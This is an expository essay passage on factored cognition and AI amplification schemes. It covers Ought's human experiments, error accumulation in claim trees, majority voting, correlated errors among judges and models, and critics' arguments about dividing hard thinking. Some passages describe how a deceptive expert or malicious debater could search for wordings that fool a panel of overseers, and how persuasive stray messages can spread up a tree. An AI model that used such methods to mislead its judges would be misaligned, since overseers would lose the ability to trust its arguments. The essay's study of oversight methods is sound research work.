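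Other divided tasks fall between the two. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run. After nearly 2,000 sessions, they had a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system. A successful build is a demanding automatic test, but unlike a proof, it covers only the code that someone has tried compiling.

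The classification also shows how well people had checked the work before. Most of the problems that Axiom found in the published articles were minor, such as typing errors and missing conditions, but it called 34 of them noteworthy. The most substantial concerned a key result, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, says that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Huxiu dates the faulty argument to 1986. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues reached the theorem by a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

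Specialists had relied for 40 years on an argument with a false step, even though they could read as much of the proof as they liked and had no opponent trying to mislead them. Still, 34 noteworthy problems in 15,000 pages, with the final theorem intact, is a good record for a proof that nobody could check alone. Mathematicians had the advantage that many of them used the same results for different purposes, which would probably have exposed a false theorem but would not expose a bad proof of a true one.

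FormaTheoria, a system from a separate project at Tsinghua University, works directly from old papers on the same classification but still needs people for some decisions. By August 2026 it had formalised four major theorems, according to a Chinese news report, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (Han, 2026). The last of them rests on a network of 30,298 mathematical statements, whose longest chain of dependence has 458 levels. Lean can check every link in that chain, but not whether a formal definition matches the meaning intended in the original paper. Two of the classic texts define the same term in conflicting ways. When the system finds something doubtful, it stops and refers the question to a person.

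## What depth does to errors: the cases compared

The experiments with people differed in the task, in how much each participant could see, and in what stopped them from succeeding.

| Experiment | What each person saw | Depth reached | Result | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic, 2018: reading-test questions | One workspace, usually for 90 seconds | Not reported | A few questions finished | Trees took 1–2 hours for a 5–10 minute question |
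| Relay, 2018: programming puzzles | The whole puzzle and all notes, for 10 minutes | Chains of up to 41 players | 4 of 40 puzzles solved | Too little time to understand earlier work |
| Expert games, 2019: questions about a hidden text | At most 650 characters | Not reported | No reliable success | Accidental mistakes, weak strategies, unfinished trees |
| Film reviews, 2020: claims about a hidden review | One step of the argument | 2 levels | 34 of 49 verdicts right | Judges overlooked missing evidence |
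| OpenAI's debates, 2019: physics puzzles | The whole debate | One path through a larger argument | Early debates far below the 90 per cent target | Ambiguous claims and arguments too long to check |

Ought never reported a completed, scored test of a tree deeper than two levels. Some Mosaic trees may have been deeper, but Ought finished few of them and did not relate the answers to tree depth. The one tree from 2019 whose size Ought published never produced a verdict. OpenAI's book summaries reached four levels, but a language model wrote them and a program chose how to split the books. Claims about how human judges perform in deep trees are therefore projections from their performance on single steps.

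### How errors build up

The projection is easiest for the weakest-link rule, under which a claim passes only if every step of its argument does. Suppose judges wrongly reject a sound step with probability a, independently of the other steps. A true claim with n sound steps then survives with probability

(1 − a)^n.

If every claim above the lowest level rests on three subclaims, an argument of depth 1 has 1 step, one of depth 2 has 1 + 3 = 4, and one of depth 5 has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121.

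| Depth | Steps | Survival of a true claim if a = 0.1 | Highest a that allows 90% survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.66 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 13 | 0.25 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.015 | 0.0026 |
| 5 | 121 | 0.000003 | 0.00087 |

Judges who accept 90% of sound steps would accept a true claim at depth 5 about three times in a million. To accept 90% of true claims at that depth, they could reject only about one sound step in 1,150.

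At depth 2, the film-review judges accepted 10 of 24 true claims, and the arguments averaged 4.2 steps. If every step was equally likely to be rejected, the judges rejected about 19 per cent of steps. At that rate, they would accept a true claim at depth 5 about once in 90 billion tries. This estimate overstates their error rate, since some of the steps they rejected were badly supported, but no plausible correction would make them accurate enough for depth 5.

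A fairer objection is that a, the error rate per step, should fall as the tree grows, because people split an argument to make each step easier. If the steps become easy enough, depth does no harm. With three branches, each new level slightly more than triples the number of steps, so a has to fall by slightly more than a factor of three per level to keep survival constant. The film reviews don't show whether it does. Judges rejected 64 per cent of true claims at depth 1, where there was only one step, against an estimated 19 per cent per step at depth 2. But Ought used different percentiles and thresholds at the two depths, so the lower rate may not mean that the steps became easier.

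The formula also assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If the same careless group judged a whole tree, errors would tend to cluster in that tree, and more true claims would survive than the table shows. In the extreme case, where judges get either every step right or every step wrong, a true claim survives with probability 0.9 at any depth.

When workers produce an answer instead of judging one, errors cluster for another reason, which is that later work builds on earlier mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a study of AI agents that work through 20 to 200 steps, found that one wrong step makes the next roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. For such a run, *a* in the formula has to be the chance of a first mistake. The average error rate would be too pessimistic because it also counts the mistakes that follow from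 the first.

False claims behave differently. Let b be the probability that judges miss a bad step. A false claim with exactly one bad step passes only if they miss it and also accept the n − 1 sound steps, which happens with probability

b × (1 − a)^(n − 1).

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, a false claim passes 22 per cent of the time at depth 2 and almost never at depth 5, but true claims almost never pass at depth 5 either. Dividing the first formula by the second gives (1 − a)/b, which is 3 at every depth, so a true claim is always three times as likely to pass as a false one. If true and false claims are equally common, three quarters of the accepted claims are true, whether the argument has one step or 121.

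They do help when a false conclusion requires several bad steps. With two bad steps, the ratio becomes 3² = 9, and 90 per cent of accepted claims are true. The later debate protocols rely on the same property.

### How many judges a step needs

Both kinds of error can be reduced if several people judge each step and the majority decides. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters are independent and each is right more often than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

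Suppose each judge is wrong 30 per cent of the time. The majority of three judges is wrong 21.6 per cent of the time, a modest gain for three times the work. With nine judges the error rate falls just below 10 per cent, which is enough for 90 per cent survival over a single step. To keep 90 per cent survival at depth 2, each of the four steps needs 23 judges. At depth 5, the error rate per step has to fall to 0.087 per cent, which takes 57 judges per step.

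The number of judges per step grows slowly because each extra pair of judges removes a roughly constant share of the remaining error. The total number of judgements grows much faster. With 57 judges at each of 121 steps, a single claim would need 6,897 judgements, while an argument about a film review received about 32 judgements. If each judgement took five minutes, the claim would take 575 hours, nearly four weeks of the total time Ought's participants were contributing in October 2019.

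Judges can save much of this work by voting one at a time and stopping once one answer is k votes ahead of the other. With judges who are wrong 30 per cent of the time, a lead of nine votes is enough at depth 5. Easy steps need fewer votes than close ones, but the average is about 22, which reduces the total to roughly 2,700.

### Christiano's reliability amplification

In 2016, Christiano proposed a second procedure, reliability amplification, to keep failures from multiplying with every round of amplification. It gives up some capability to make failures rarer.

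In the simplest form of the procedure, three copies of a system discuss a decision and each proposes an action. All three then say which proposals they approve of, and the procedure picks at random among those with the most approval. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of being bad, two or more are bad only about 0.03 per cent of the time, but exactly one is bad nearly 3 per cent of the time. If the procedure instead chose at random from all three proposals, the failure rate would still be 1 per cent, the same as with one copy. The procedure therefore improves on a single copy only if the two good copies can recognise a good proposal.

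Suppose each round of amplification combines ten parts, which makes failure about ten times as likely, and then takes a vote among three copies of the result. In the best case, two working copies always outvote a failed one, so the vote fails only if at least two copies fail. If the failure rate starts at 1 per cent, amplification raises it to 9.6 per cent and the vote lowers it only to 2.6 per cent, which is worse than at the start. If it starts at 0.1 per cent, it rises to 1 per cent and then falls to 0.03 per cent, and the next round lowers it again. Under these assumptions, the scheme works only if the initial failure rate is below roughly one in 300, and less reliable voting would require an even lower rate.

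Computers have long used repetition to correct errors, but Christiano saw several ways in which voting on open-ended decisions is harder. Correct calculations of a sum all give the same answer, whereas a request for advice may have 99 good answers and one bad one. If the good copies each give a different answer and can't tell which are good, a vote can't bring the failure rate below 1 per cent. Decisions may also depend on an earlier plan. If only the copy that wins the first vote knows how to continue, the others can't replace it when it fails, so the copies would have to agree on a plan as well as a first step.

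He also assumed that the copies have similar abilities. A bad participant much cleverer than the others could sway the vote or propose something whose faults they can't see. Voting also makes each copy less capable, because it has to spend part of its limited time discussing other proposals.

One reader objected that the scheme assumes a small chance of failure on every question. If the system usually fails on a certain kind of question, combining copies makes failure on those questions more likely. Christiano treated this as a separate problem, which he called security amplification. The distinction matters for human judges because a person who occasionally misreads a step can have the same average error rate as one who reliably falls for a certain kind of argument.

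### A million moves without a mistake

Step-by-step voting has worked on a far larger scale than Ought attempted, with language models in place of people. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Twenty discs require 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move would have ruined the result.

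Each call to the model covered one move. The model, the small GPT-4.1 mini, received the rules, the previous move, the current position of the discs, and a strategy for choosing the next move. It had to return the move and the new position, which went to the next call. For each move the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead. If p is the chance that a single vote is right, and all wrong votes go to the same rival answer, the chance of choosing correctly with a lead of k votes is

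1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k),

and the chance of getting all s steps right is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

At an error rate of one in 1,000, a model working without votes would make about 1,000 mistakes over the million moves. With voting, the chance of a perfect run is about 35 per cent at k = 2 and 99.9 per cent at k = 3. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

The necessary lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For judges who are wrong 30 per cent of the time, going from 121 steps to a million raises k from 9 to 20 for a target of 90 per cent survival. In principle, then, depth alone is no obstacle to voting, because the number of votes per step stays moderate and the total is nearly proportional to the size of the tree.

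The conditions are demanding, however. Meyerson and colleagues assumed that someone had already defined the steps, and they put the strategy into every prompt, so no call had to work out how to solve the puzzle. Each move had exactly one correct answer, and a program counted two votes as equal only if they matched exactly. The correct answer also had to be more likely than any single wrong one at every step. In Stuhlmüller's hardest cases, no one has defined the steps in advance, and Ought's film reviews often didn't meet the other conditions.

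Meyerson and colleagues began to remove the first condition. In a smaller experiment, models also proposed and voted on ways to split a multiplication, down to a maximum depth of five. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent of those with six-digit numbers. This experiment tests the splitting as well as the steps, although arithmetic textbooks already teach ways to split a multiplication.

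Even in the Towers of Hanoi, the errors were not entirely random. Most moves were settled after a few votes, but move 10,241 needed 18. The prompt listed the discs on each peg from bottom to top, and several answers moved disc 13, the first disc listed, as if it were on top. The correct move was disc 2. The right answer won in the end, but if slightly more than half of the answers had contained this error, extra votes would have confirmed it.

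The team reduced such errors by discarding any answer that was very long or in the wrong format. Long answers often came from a model that had become confused early and kept going in circles. When the team instead allowed long answers and used a program to repair badly formatted ones, more steps received two wrong first votes than would be expected if the errors were independent. Discarding those answers removed many of these cases. Ought could have tried something similar with people, since its judges explained every judgement in writing, but a judge who has missed a gap in an argument may still write a clear explanation.

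### When judges make the same mistake

Voting corrects random errors but not shared ones, which affect most judges at the same step. Suppose 60 per cent of judges overlook the gap in an argument like the one about the Chinese film. A panel of 57 will then reach the right verdict about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for a single judge. Likewise, if 60 per cent of judges misread just one of the 121 sound steps behind a true claim, the claim will survive such panels at most 6 per cent of the time.

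An average error rate doesn't show whether judges make the same mistakes. Judges can correct one another if each is wrong on a different 30 per cent of steps, but if they are all wrong on the same 30 per cent, more votes only make the group look more certain.

For two judges, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that both accept a false claim as

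p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the judges' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first part is the chance that both go wrong independently, and the second is the extra chance from shared causes. If both accept 30 per cent of false claims and ρ is 0, they accept the same false claim 9 per cent of the time. With ρ = 0.3 the figure is 15.3 per cent, and with ρ = 1 it is the full 30 per cent, so the second judge adds nothing.

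The best measurements of shared error come from language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, which is much like judging one step of a claim tree. To express how much the votes overlap, he used a formula from survey research,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

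where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On the main set of questions φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. However many similar judges one added, the total would stay below 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The nine models together were right 72.0 per cent of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. The best single model did almost as well as the panel, at 71.8 per cent. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step before voting made their errors more alike.

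Kohli estimated that panels of ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of question. People's errors therefore seem to overlap less than models' errors do, but the estimate doesn't measure how often most people are wrong together, because it counted whatever the majority of 100 people chose as the correct answer. The verdicts of Ought's film-review judges could be compared with the review itself, and those judges did share a tendency to believe.

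*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Better judges may not solve the problem of shared errors, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

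Choosing judges who differ from one another may reduce their shared errors only modestly. When Gorbett and colleagues used one of their methods to read verdicts from models' internal activity, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, because much of the overlap came from the models' individual error rates.

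They also propose a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the truth. They ask each judge about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two judges accept both statements, they must share an error. When the researchers adjusted for models' general tendency to say yes, up to 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false. Contradictions alone proved that at least 11 per cent were false.

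This test would suit judges like Ought's, who tended to believe whatever claim they read. Two groups could get the same evidence, with one shown the claim "The reviewer was glad that the film's politics spread" and the other shown the opposite. If both groups agreed with the claim they saw, the evidence was too weak to decide between them, and nobody would have to read the review to know it. But the test can't detect a judge who consistently believes the false claim and rejects the true one.

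A deceptive expert makes shared mistakes more common because she can search for wordings that cause them. Suppose only one in 100 wordings of a false step fools most judges. Honest authors will rarely use it by chance, so trials with ordinary arguments would suggest that the panel is reliable. An expert who drafts 100 versions has a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one that works, though she must also be able to tell which one it is. Training a model on the panel's verdicts amounts to the same search. Researchers therefore have to measure a panel's error rate using arguments from people or systems that are trying hard to fool it.

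### Checking every step or following one path

At depth 5, an argument that splits three ways at each level has 121 steps, but a path from the main claim to the lowest level has only five. Assigning 25 judges to each step is enough for a 90 per cent chance of getting all five right. That takes 125 judgements, compared with 6,897 for all 121 steps. Debate and Ought's Most Interesting Branch both save work by following a single path.

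The saving depends on an expert who knows where the flaw is. Reaching a particular step at the lowest level takes four choices among three branches. An honest expert who chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time reaches it 66 per cent of the time. One who guesses reaches it once in 81 attempts, and an obfuscated argument can force even a real expert to guess. If judges check every step, nobody needs to know where to look, but the judges must recognise the bad step when they come to it, which the second expert's rebuttal often makes possible.

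When the claim is true, following one path also lets a malicious expert contest whichever sound step is easiest to misunderstand. The result therefore depends on the judges' error rate on the step they judge worst, rather than on an average one. Checking every step takes more work and doesn't avoid this problem, because under the weakest-link rule the worst step also decides the outcome.

The two methods fail differently when many steps are slightly doubtful. Checking only one path through the tree doesn't show how much doubt there is elsewhere. Judges who check everything collect that information, but the weakest-link rule then discards most of it by turning every probability into a yes or a no.

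### When every judge is right

A tree can give a wrong answer even if nobody misjudges any step. If an argument has 121 independent steps, each 99 per cent likely to hold, the chance that they all hold is 0.99^121, or about 30 per cent. Yet every step would easily pass any threshold Ought considered. Adding judges would make the 99 per cent estimate more precise, but it would not make the steps more likely to hold.

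The opposite can happen when evidence is strong only in combination, as in the film critic's account of Ruth's bad day. Suppose a review contains 12 independent hints, each twice as likely to appear if the critic liked the film as if she didn't. A judge who starts undecided and sees one hint should put the probability that she liked it at 67 per cent, which is below the 69 per cent threshold Ought used at depth 1. A tree that makes each hint a separate step would therefore reject all 12, even though together they make the odds that she liked the film 4,096 to 1.

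Passing probabilities up the tree would help with both examples if somebody knows how the pieces depend on one another. Twelve hints from the same joke are much weaker evidence than twelve from different paragraphs. A judge who sees one hint can't tell whether the others come from the same joke, and the person who combines the probabilities has to work this out from answers that may not mention where the hints came from.

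Sometimes the solution is to let workers see more. *LEAD* (2026) describes attempts to solve Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two sets of pieces must change places, one move at a time. Voting on isolated moves worked for the Towers of Hanoi but failed here, because the model kept giving the same wrong answer on certain hard moves, and adding votes didn't change it. The system did better when it also explored what would happen several moves later and combined the votes from different steps, which could reveal that a move that looked right in isolation led nowhere.

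## The dispute over whether hard thinking can be divided

The checkers system improved when it could look more than one move ahead, and several critics think hard problems nearly always require something similar. In their view, somebody has to hold most of the problem in mind. If they are right, isolated workers can't solve such a problem by dividing it up, however carefully each one works, because none of them sees enough of it.

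### Knowledge that has to be in one head

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, bases his doubts on his experience of engineering teams. He accepts that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could alone, but he has found that they do it by constantly explaining things to one another until they all understand much of the same material. They need this overlap because abstractions, the short descriptions that let people use a part without knowing how it works, "leak" when the details they hide turn out to matter. If 100 people each spent a tenth as long on the same device, Byrnes would expect the project to collapse.

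At his last job he would sketch a project's algorithms, study the specifications of its lasers and chips, and work out what the users needed, although he wasn't the best person for any of these tasks. Sometimes the best solution to a laser problem was a different algorithm. A worker who is asked only how to fix the laser can't suggest changing the algorithm if she has never heard of it. The worker who gave her the question could ask about the algorithm, but only if that worker already suspects a connection.

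Byrnes compares factored cognition to presenting a report at a meeting and then leaving the room. Python programs mostly run the same way on Windows and on a Mac, but file locations can cause trouble. Suppose a team overlooks this exception. A colleague who knows about it can sit quietly for an hour and speak up when somebody mentions a file location. In a tree of workers, she would answer her assigned question and leave before the subject came up.

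Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays on factored cognition, replied that a problem like this may still be solvable, and Byrnes agreed. Harth thinks a good subproblem is one whose answer is short. An hour's thought about a chess position produces too many observations to summarise briefly, but examining one move may show only that it is terrible. Similarly, a company that needs 900,000 lines of code can give 300,000 to each of three teams. If each team needs only a brief description of the other two parts, its job is just slightly harder than a separate project of 300,000 lines.

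One of Harth's readers pointed out a drawback that this example leaves out. If one team writes an app for iPhones and another writes the Android version, the second team can save a lot of work by copying the first team's design, but not if it sees only a brief description. Harth also conceded that people often don't know how to split a subject well until they have thought about it for a long time.

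### Learning which questions to ask

Harth came to see this as the main weakness of a tree of workers. A chess player may study many lines of play before she notices that one enemy bishop causes most of her trouble, and only then can she ask how to deal with the bishop. In his simple model, each answer increases a person's understanding by a fixed fraction c, so after t questions her progress is

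f(t) = (1 + c)^t.

Suppose a worker has time to ask her helpers only 20 questions, but their answers are excellent and each increases her understanding by 10 per cent. These gains compound, so her understanding grows 6.7-fold. Someone who works alone for years might gain only 0.1 per cent from each question, but after 10,000 questions her understanding would have grown about 22,000-fold. Adding helpers may improve the answers the worker gets, but it doesn't give her more time to build on them.

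The worker could ask her helpers which questions to ask, the pattern Stuhlmüller considered most important. Harth doubts that this removes the difficulty. If good questions depend on the answers to earlier ones, finding them all in advance is about as hard as solving the original problem. To get advice halfway through, the worker would have to write down everything she has understood so far.

The model assumes part of its conclusion by treating a worker's understanding as lost when her time runs out. A successor with good notes could start with some of that understanding. But relay players often needed much of their ten minutes just to understand what others had done.

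Harth gave an 85 per cent probability that Ought would not get people to solve something like the hardest exercise in a textbook if they didn't know the subject and had at most 30 minutes each. Ought published no such attempt, so his prediction came true without a real test.

Shah doesn't expect a small group to solve hard textbook exercises either, at least without the reuse and automation that Ought had planned, and he doubts that Ought ever expected it. He thinks Ought chose tests that would support a case for safety if they succeeded but wouldn't rule out factored cognition if they failed. He accepts that amplification might work even if nobody can ever demonstrate it with people on such exercises. His position is reasonable, but it means that affordable experiments can do little to prove him wrong.

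### Workers who live for one day

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had raised a related objection in MIRI's 2018 *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies between Yudkowsky's paragraphs.

Yudkowsky imagined bright workers who each live for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and can understand algebra by evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives without calculating all of them. He chose this example because no everyday comparison explains it well enough for an engineer to work from, whereas a second derivative can be explained as acceleration. The workers could carry out the steps of an intelligent program that made the invention, but they would understand the invention no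 better than a dog trained to carry out the same steps.

Yudkowsky called such a group a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and produces sensible Chinese replies by following written rules. Even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the man can't use it to order the food he likes, because he doesn't know what the symbols mean. Yudkowsky thinks that, similarly, if nobody in the tree understands Hessian-free optimization, the workers can't tell whether the tree is using it for good or evil, even if they all have good intentions.

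A worker can endorse her own step without having an opinion on what the steps achieve together. This is a problem for Stuhlmüller's hope that small steps people endorse would make a system safer.

Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He argued that systems become misaligned because of specific optimization pressures, rather than by drifting. He therefore wanted to start with weak agents that have no harmful optimization, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. He also agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as she likes. But he believed that people would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter, even if each had only a short time.

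Yudkowsky thought a civilisation of long-lived copies of Paul Christiano could do good things. But he understood the plan to require short-lived workers, because nobody could collect enough training examples if each one took a person a month. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent the wheel.

Christiano concluded that they disagreed about the "decomposability of cognitive work". He hoped to find simple tasks on which they expected different results, then run the experiments. Hessian-free optimization was unsuitable because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. The two men did not agree on another task in this exchange, so Ought's later results could not show which of them was right.

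### What companies show

Wentworth described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy in a 2022 essay, which he called a rant and said was harsher than his considered opinion. He wrote that recent graduates may find it plausible that people can divide up mental work, but anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen employees knows that people do it badly. In his view, most bureaucrats are decent people who want to help, but their organisations struggle because it is hard to coordinate people and to define clearly what one part of a project needs from another.

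Wentworth also considered Ought's results predictable. He recalls asking Christiano in the summer of 2019 what the plan was once the experiments inevitably failed, and Christiano answered that he would go back to more foundational research. If that date is right, Wentworth wasn't predicting the Relay results, which Ought had reported at the end of 2018.

Before anyone had played, Shah predicted that a relay would take more than 50 times as long as he would to solve one hard puzzle, which meant over 250 hours and 1,500 turns. He thought the players would probably never solve it unless one of them could do it alone in ten minutes. He was more hopeful about 45-minute puzzles, and later said he would have been much more optimistic with 30-minute turns. The results fit his pessimism, but they can't confirm the 50-fold figure because the players spent only 48 hours on all 40 puzzles. His forecast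 also shows that people can expect such failures and still think factored cognition is promising.

Wei Dai, who is himself sceptical of HCH, questioned whether lessons from companies apply to it. Economists attribute many inefficiencies of firms and markets to people's differing interests, and most of these would disappear from their models if everyone wanted the same thing. Copies of one person would presumably share a goal, and an idealised HCH tree has unlimited free labour for coordination.

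Wentworth replied that people with a common goal still lack information. People can learn from a price, for example, how much others need something, which is useful even if nobody is selfish. Another reader described a shared house whose members spent hours each week negotiating rules during the COVID-19 pandemic. They negotiated much less after they switched to charging a member one dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection the member took on, even though they already trusted each other to report risks honestly.

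Dai accepted this but pointed out that selfish people also have a reason to misstate their costs, which prevents some worthwhile exchanges. Dai added that if labour is free, having to do a lot of detailed work to find out what others know need not be a serious problem. Wentworth answered that, in his experience, start-ups of about 20 people still had plenty of trouble coordinating, even though nearly everyone wanted the company to succeed. Ought's volunteers also had trouble coordinating when they couldn't agree on what a worker should do with unused time, though they had practised for only a few hours.

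Shah also noted that the AI systems in a tree, unlike the people in a bureaucracy, could be identical and care only about the task, which would leave little room for office politics. Wentworth saw no reason to expect this of systems trained to imitate people. Shah had in mind a system that copies how people do the task but not their other desires, though he acknowledged that producing one may be the hard part.

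Shah also noted that developers could work out elaborate procedures once and give them to every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted this point and added that if so much depends on procedures, proposals should make them central, and testing them on people should be a high priority. He credited Ought with doing some of this.

Shah's other reason for caution about the comparison was size. If each agent can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate a tree of 2^100 agents, or more than 10^30. Such a tree could use strategies that no human organisation has tried. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that one could defend any idea by saying it might start working at an enormous size. Shah agreed that size helps only if each larger group does at least slightly better than the one before.

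Each man then imagined a group of copies of himself. Shah expected the group to do much better than one Shah, given time to learn and adapt a procedure. Wentworth expected the same of a small team, but thought a larger number would do fine mainly because most of them would not be used. So they agree about small teams whose members can talk freely, but disagree about very large groups whose members can't.

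### Messages that spread because they persuade

Wentworth's most specific warning is that messages can reach the top of a large tree because they are persuasive, whether or not they are true. Suppose a worker far down ignores her question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, with an argument to support it. If the argument is persuasive enough, the worker above passes it on, and so do the workers above her. A huge tree produces many such messages, and the ones that reach the top are those people are most likely to repeat.

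A small calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose every worker has ten helpers, a fraction e of workers write a stray message, and each worker above passes it on with probability q. There are 10^d workers at depth d, so the expected number of their messages that reach the top is

e × 10^d × q^d = e × (10q)^d.

If q is below one in ten, the messages die out on the way up, and if it is higher, they multiply. Suppose the tree has a depth of 20 and workers pass on ordinary stray messages 5 per cent of the time. One message in a million happens to be more persuasive, and workers pass it on 20 per cent of the time. About a million persuasive messages then reach the top for every ordinary one, even if nobody in the tree intends this.

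The same calculation suggests that workers could defend against this by discarding anything that doesn't answer their question, which may bring q below one in ten. But this doesn't stop a persuasive wrong answer to the question itself. Wentworth also expects people to reflexively leave out evidence against their own answers, which would make those answers more likely to be passed on. Shah thinks this kind of selection could become a major problem, but he sees no good evidence from real organisations that it makes groups useless.

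Another reader asked whether it would help if the people in the tree could test many of their subquestions in a laboratory. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic, because experiments give a group information that doesn't depend on what its members find convincing. In the 2026 proofs, Lean provided this kind of information about the mathematics.

### Crowd workers and small tasks

Wentworth argues that the existing world provides far more evidence about dividing work than any experiment could. Some of the most useful evidence comes from crowdsourcing websites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where strangers do short tasks for a few cents each. Researchers have used these sites to measure what happens when people split larger jobs into such tasks.

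In 2011 Aniket Kittur and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built CrowdForge, a system that divides a job among such workers and combines the results. For an encyclopedia article about New York City, one worker listed the section headings, others each found a single fact for one section, and others turned the facts into paragraphs. Five articles produced this way took an average of 36 tasks and cost $3.26 each. Kittur's team also paid eight people $3.05 each to write a whole article alone.

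Fifteen raters scored each article on scales from 1 to 5. The group articles averaged 4.01 and the individual ones 3.75, while the Simple English Wikipedia article got 3.95. The group articles also varied less in quality, although one had a bad outline, which affected everything written after it. However, the comparison controlled for pay but not for effort. Someone who gets three dollars for an entire article has little reason to work hard on it, so the result doesn't show that the group did better than a motivated individual would have.

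Kittur's team found a similar problem when it commissioned a table comparing cars for a family. A group of workers finished it in 54 tasks for $3.70, but the researchers couldn't get anyone to make such a table alone, even for more money. Splitting a job into pieces can attract people who wouldn't take on the whole. That is useful to an employer, but it is weak evidence about whether the thinking can be divided.

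In a harder test, workers turned a paper from the journal *Science*, on how social influence affects which songs become popular, into a news story. Two professional journalists helped the researchers design the process, which used 31 kinds of task and 262 contributions from workers and cost about $100. Four raters, including a journalist and the paper's first author, scored the opening passages from 1.25 to 6.25 out of 7 and the descriptions of the research from 1.8 to 4.4. The journalist was impressed by how many workers had found the main point. But none of the texts mentioned the important finding that it was very hard to predict which songs would become popular. The paper's first author said many reporters had missed it too, so the workers' isolation may not have caused the omission.

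In most of these tasks, workers knew roughly what the whole job was. Someone looking for a fact about the history of New York knows what an article on the city should contain, but workers in Mosaic couldn't count on having that kind of context. CrowdForge also couldn't split tasks repeatedly unless a designer specified each stage.

Turkomatic, which Anand Kulkarni, Matthew Can and Björn Hartmann presented in 2012, came closer to Ought's set-up. It asked crowd workers to divide a complex job themselves, then divide any parts that were still too big. Workers who planned without supervision were only partly successful. Results improved substantially when the person who had ordered the work could step in and change the plan, which requires a view of the whole job.

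Splitting work into small steps can make it more accurate. In *Break It Down* (2015), Cheng, Teevan and colleagues had 110 people add up receipts, sort lines of text or transcribe speech. Each person did one kind of task, both whole and in pieces. People sorting seven lines by how many odd numbers each contained, for example, dragged the lines into order in the whole version and compared them two at a time in the divided one. People made fewer mistakes when working in pieces on all three kinds of task, and 77 per cent preferred it. Arithmetic and sorting took longer in pieces, but transcription did not take significantly longer, perhaps because people given the whole recording already listened to it in parts.

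The same person did every piece of a task, though, and the researchers had chosen how to split it. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of small steps, but not the difficulty of doing one step in isolation or of finding the steps. Cheng and colleagues noted that many complex tasks have no obvious structure to guide such a split.

In her Stanford doctoral thesis, *Expert crowdsourcing with flash teams and organizations*, Retelny (2017) argued that people can't divide work such as web development and design into small, independent tasks that anyone could do. She helped build Foundry, a platform that assembles online experts into teams for interdependent work. In a study that year, she and her two supervisors followed 22 workers in six online teams, each developing a website according to a fixed workflow. The workflow helped the teams coordinate, but it often stopped them from changing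 the plan as they learned more. This supports Byrnes's view of design work, although Retelny's experts, unlike Ought's workers, could talk to one another.

### Some problems or every problem

None of the critics claims that all thinking resists division. Wentworth accepts that production lines and competitive markets divide some problems well, and he is much more optimistic about mathematics than about anything that involves the real world. When a reader objected that large companies accomplish things no individual could, he replied that 100 people can obviously do more in a month than one person can. Factored cognition depends on whether they can still do more when each person handles only a small part of the problem. Another reader wondered whether big companies, by definition, work on problems that can be divided, since otherwise they would have no reason to hire so many people. If so,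 their success is little evidence that other problems can be divided.

One programmer estimated from a handful of projects that a team's output grows with the square root of its size, so 100 people produce ten times as much as one. That would be very wasteful for a company, but a tree with nearly free labour would still benefit, because a million workers would produce 1,000 times as much as one. However, he had seen this pattern only in teams of up to about 100 people, who presumably could talk to each other, and nobody knows whether it holds for isolated workers or much larger groups.

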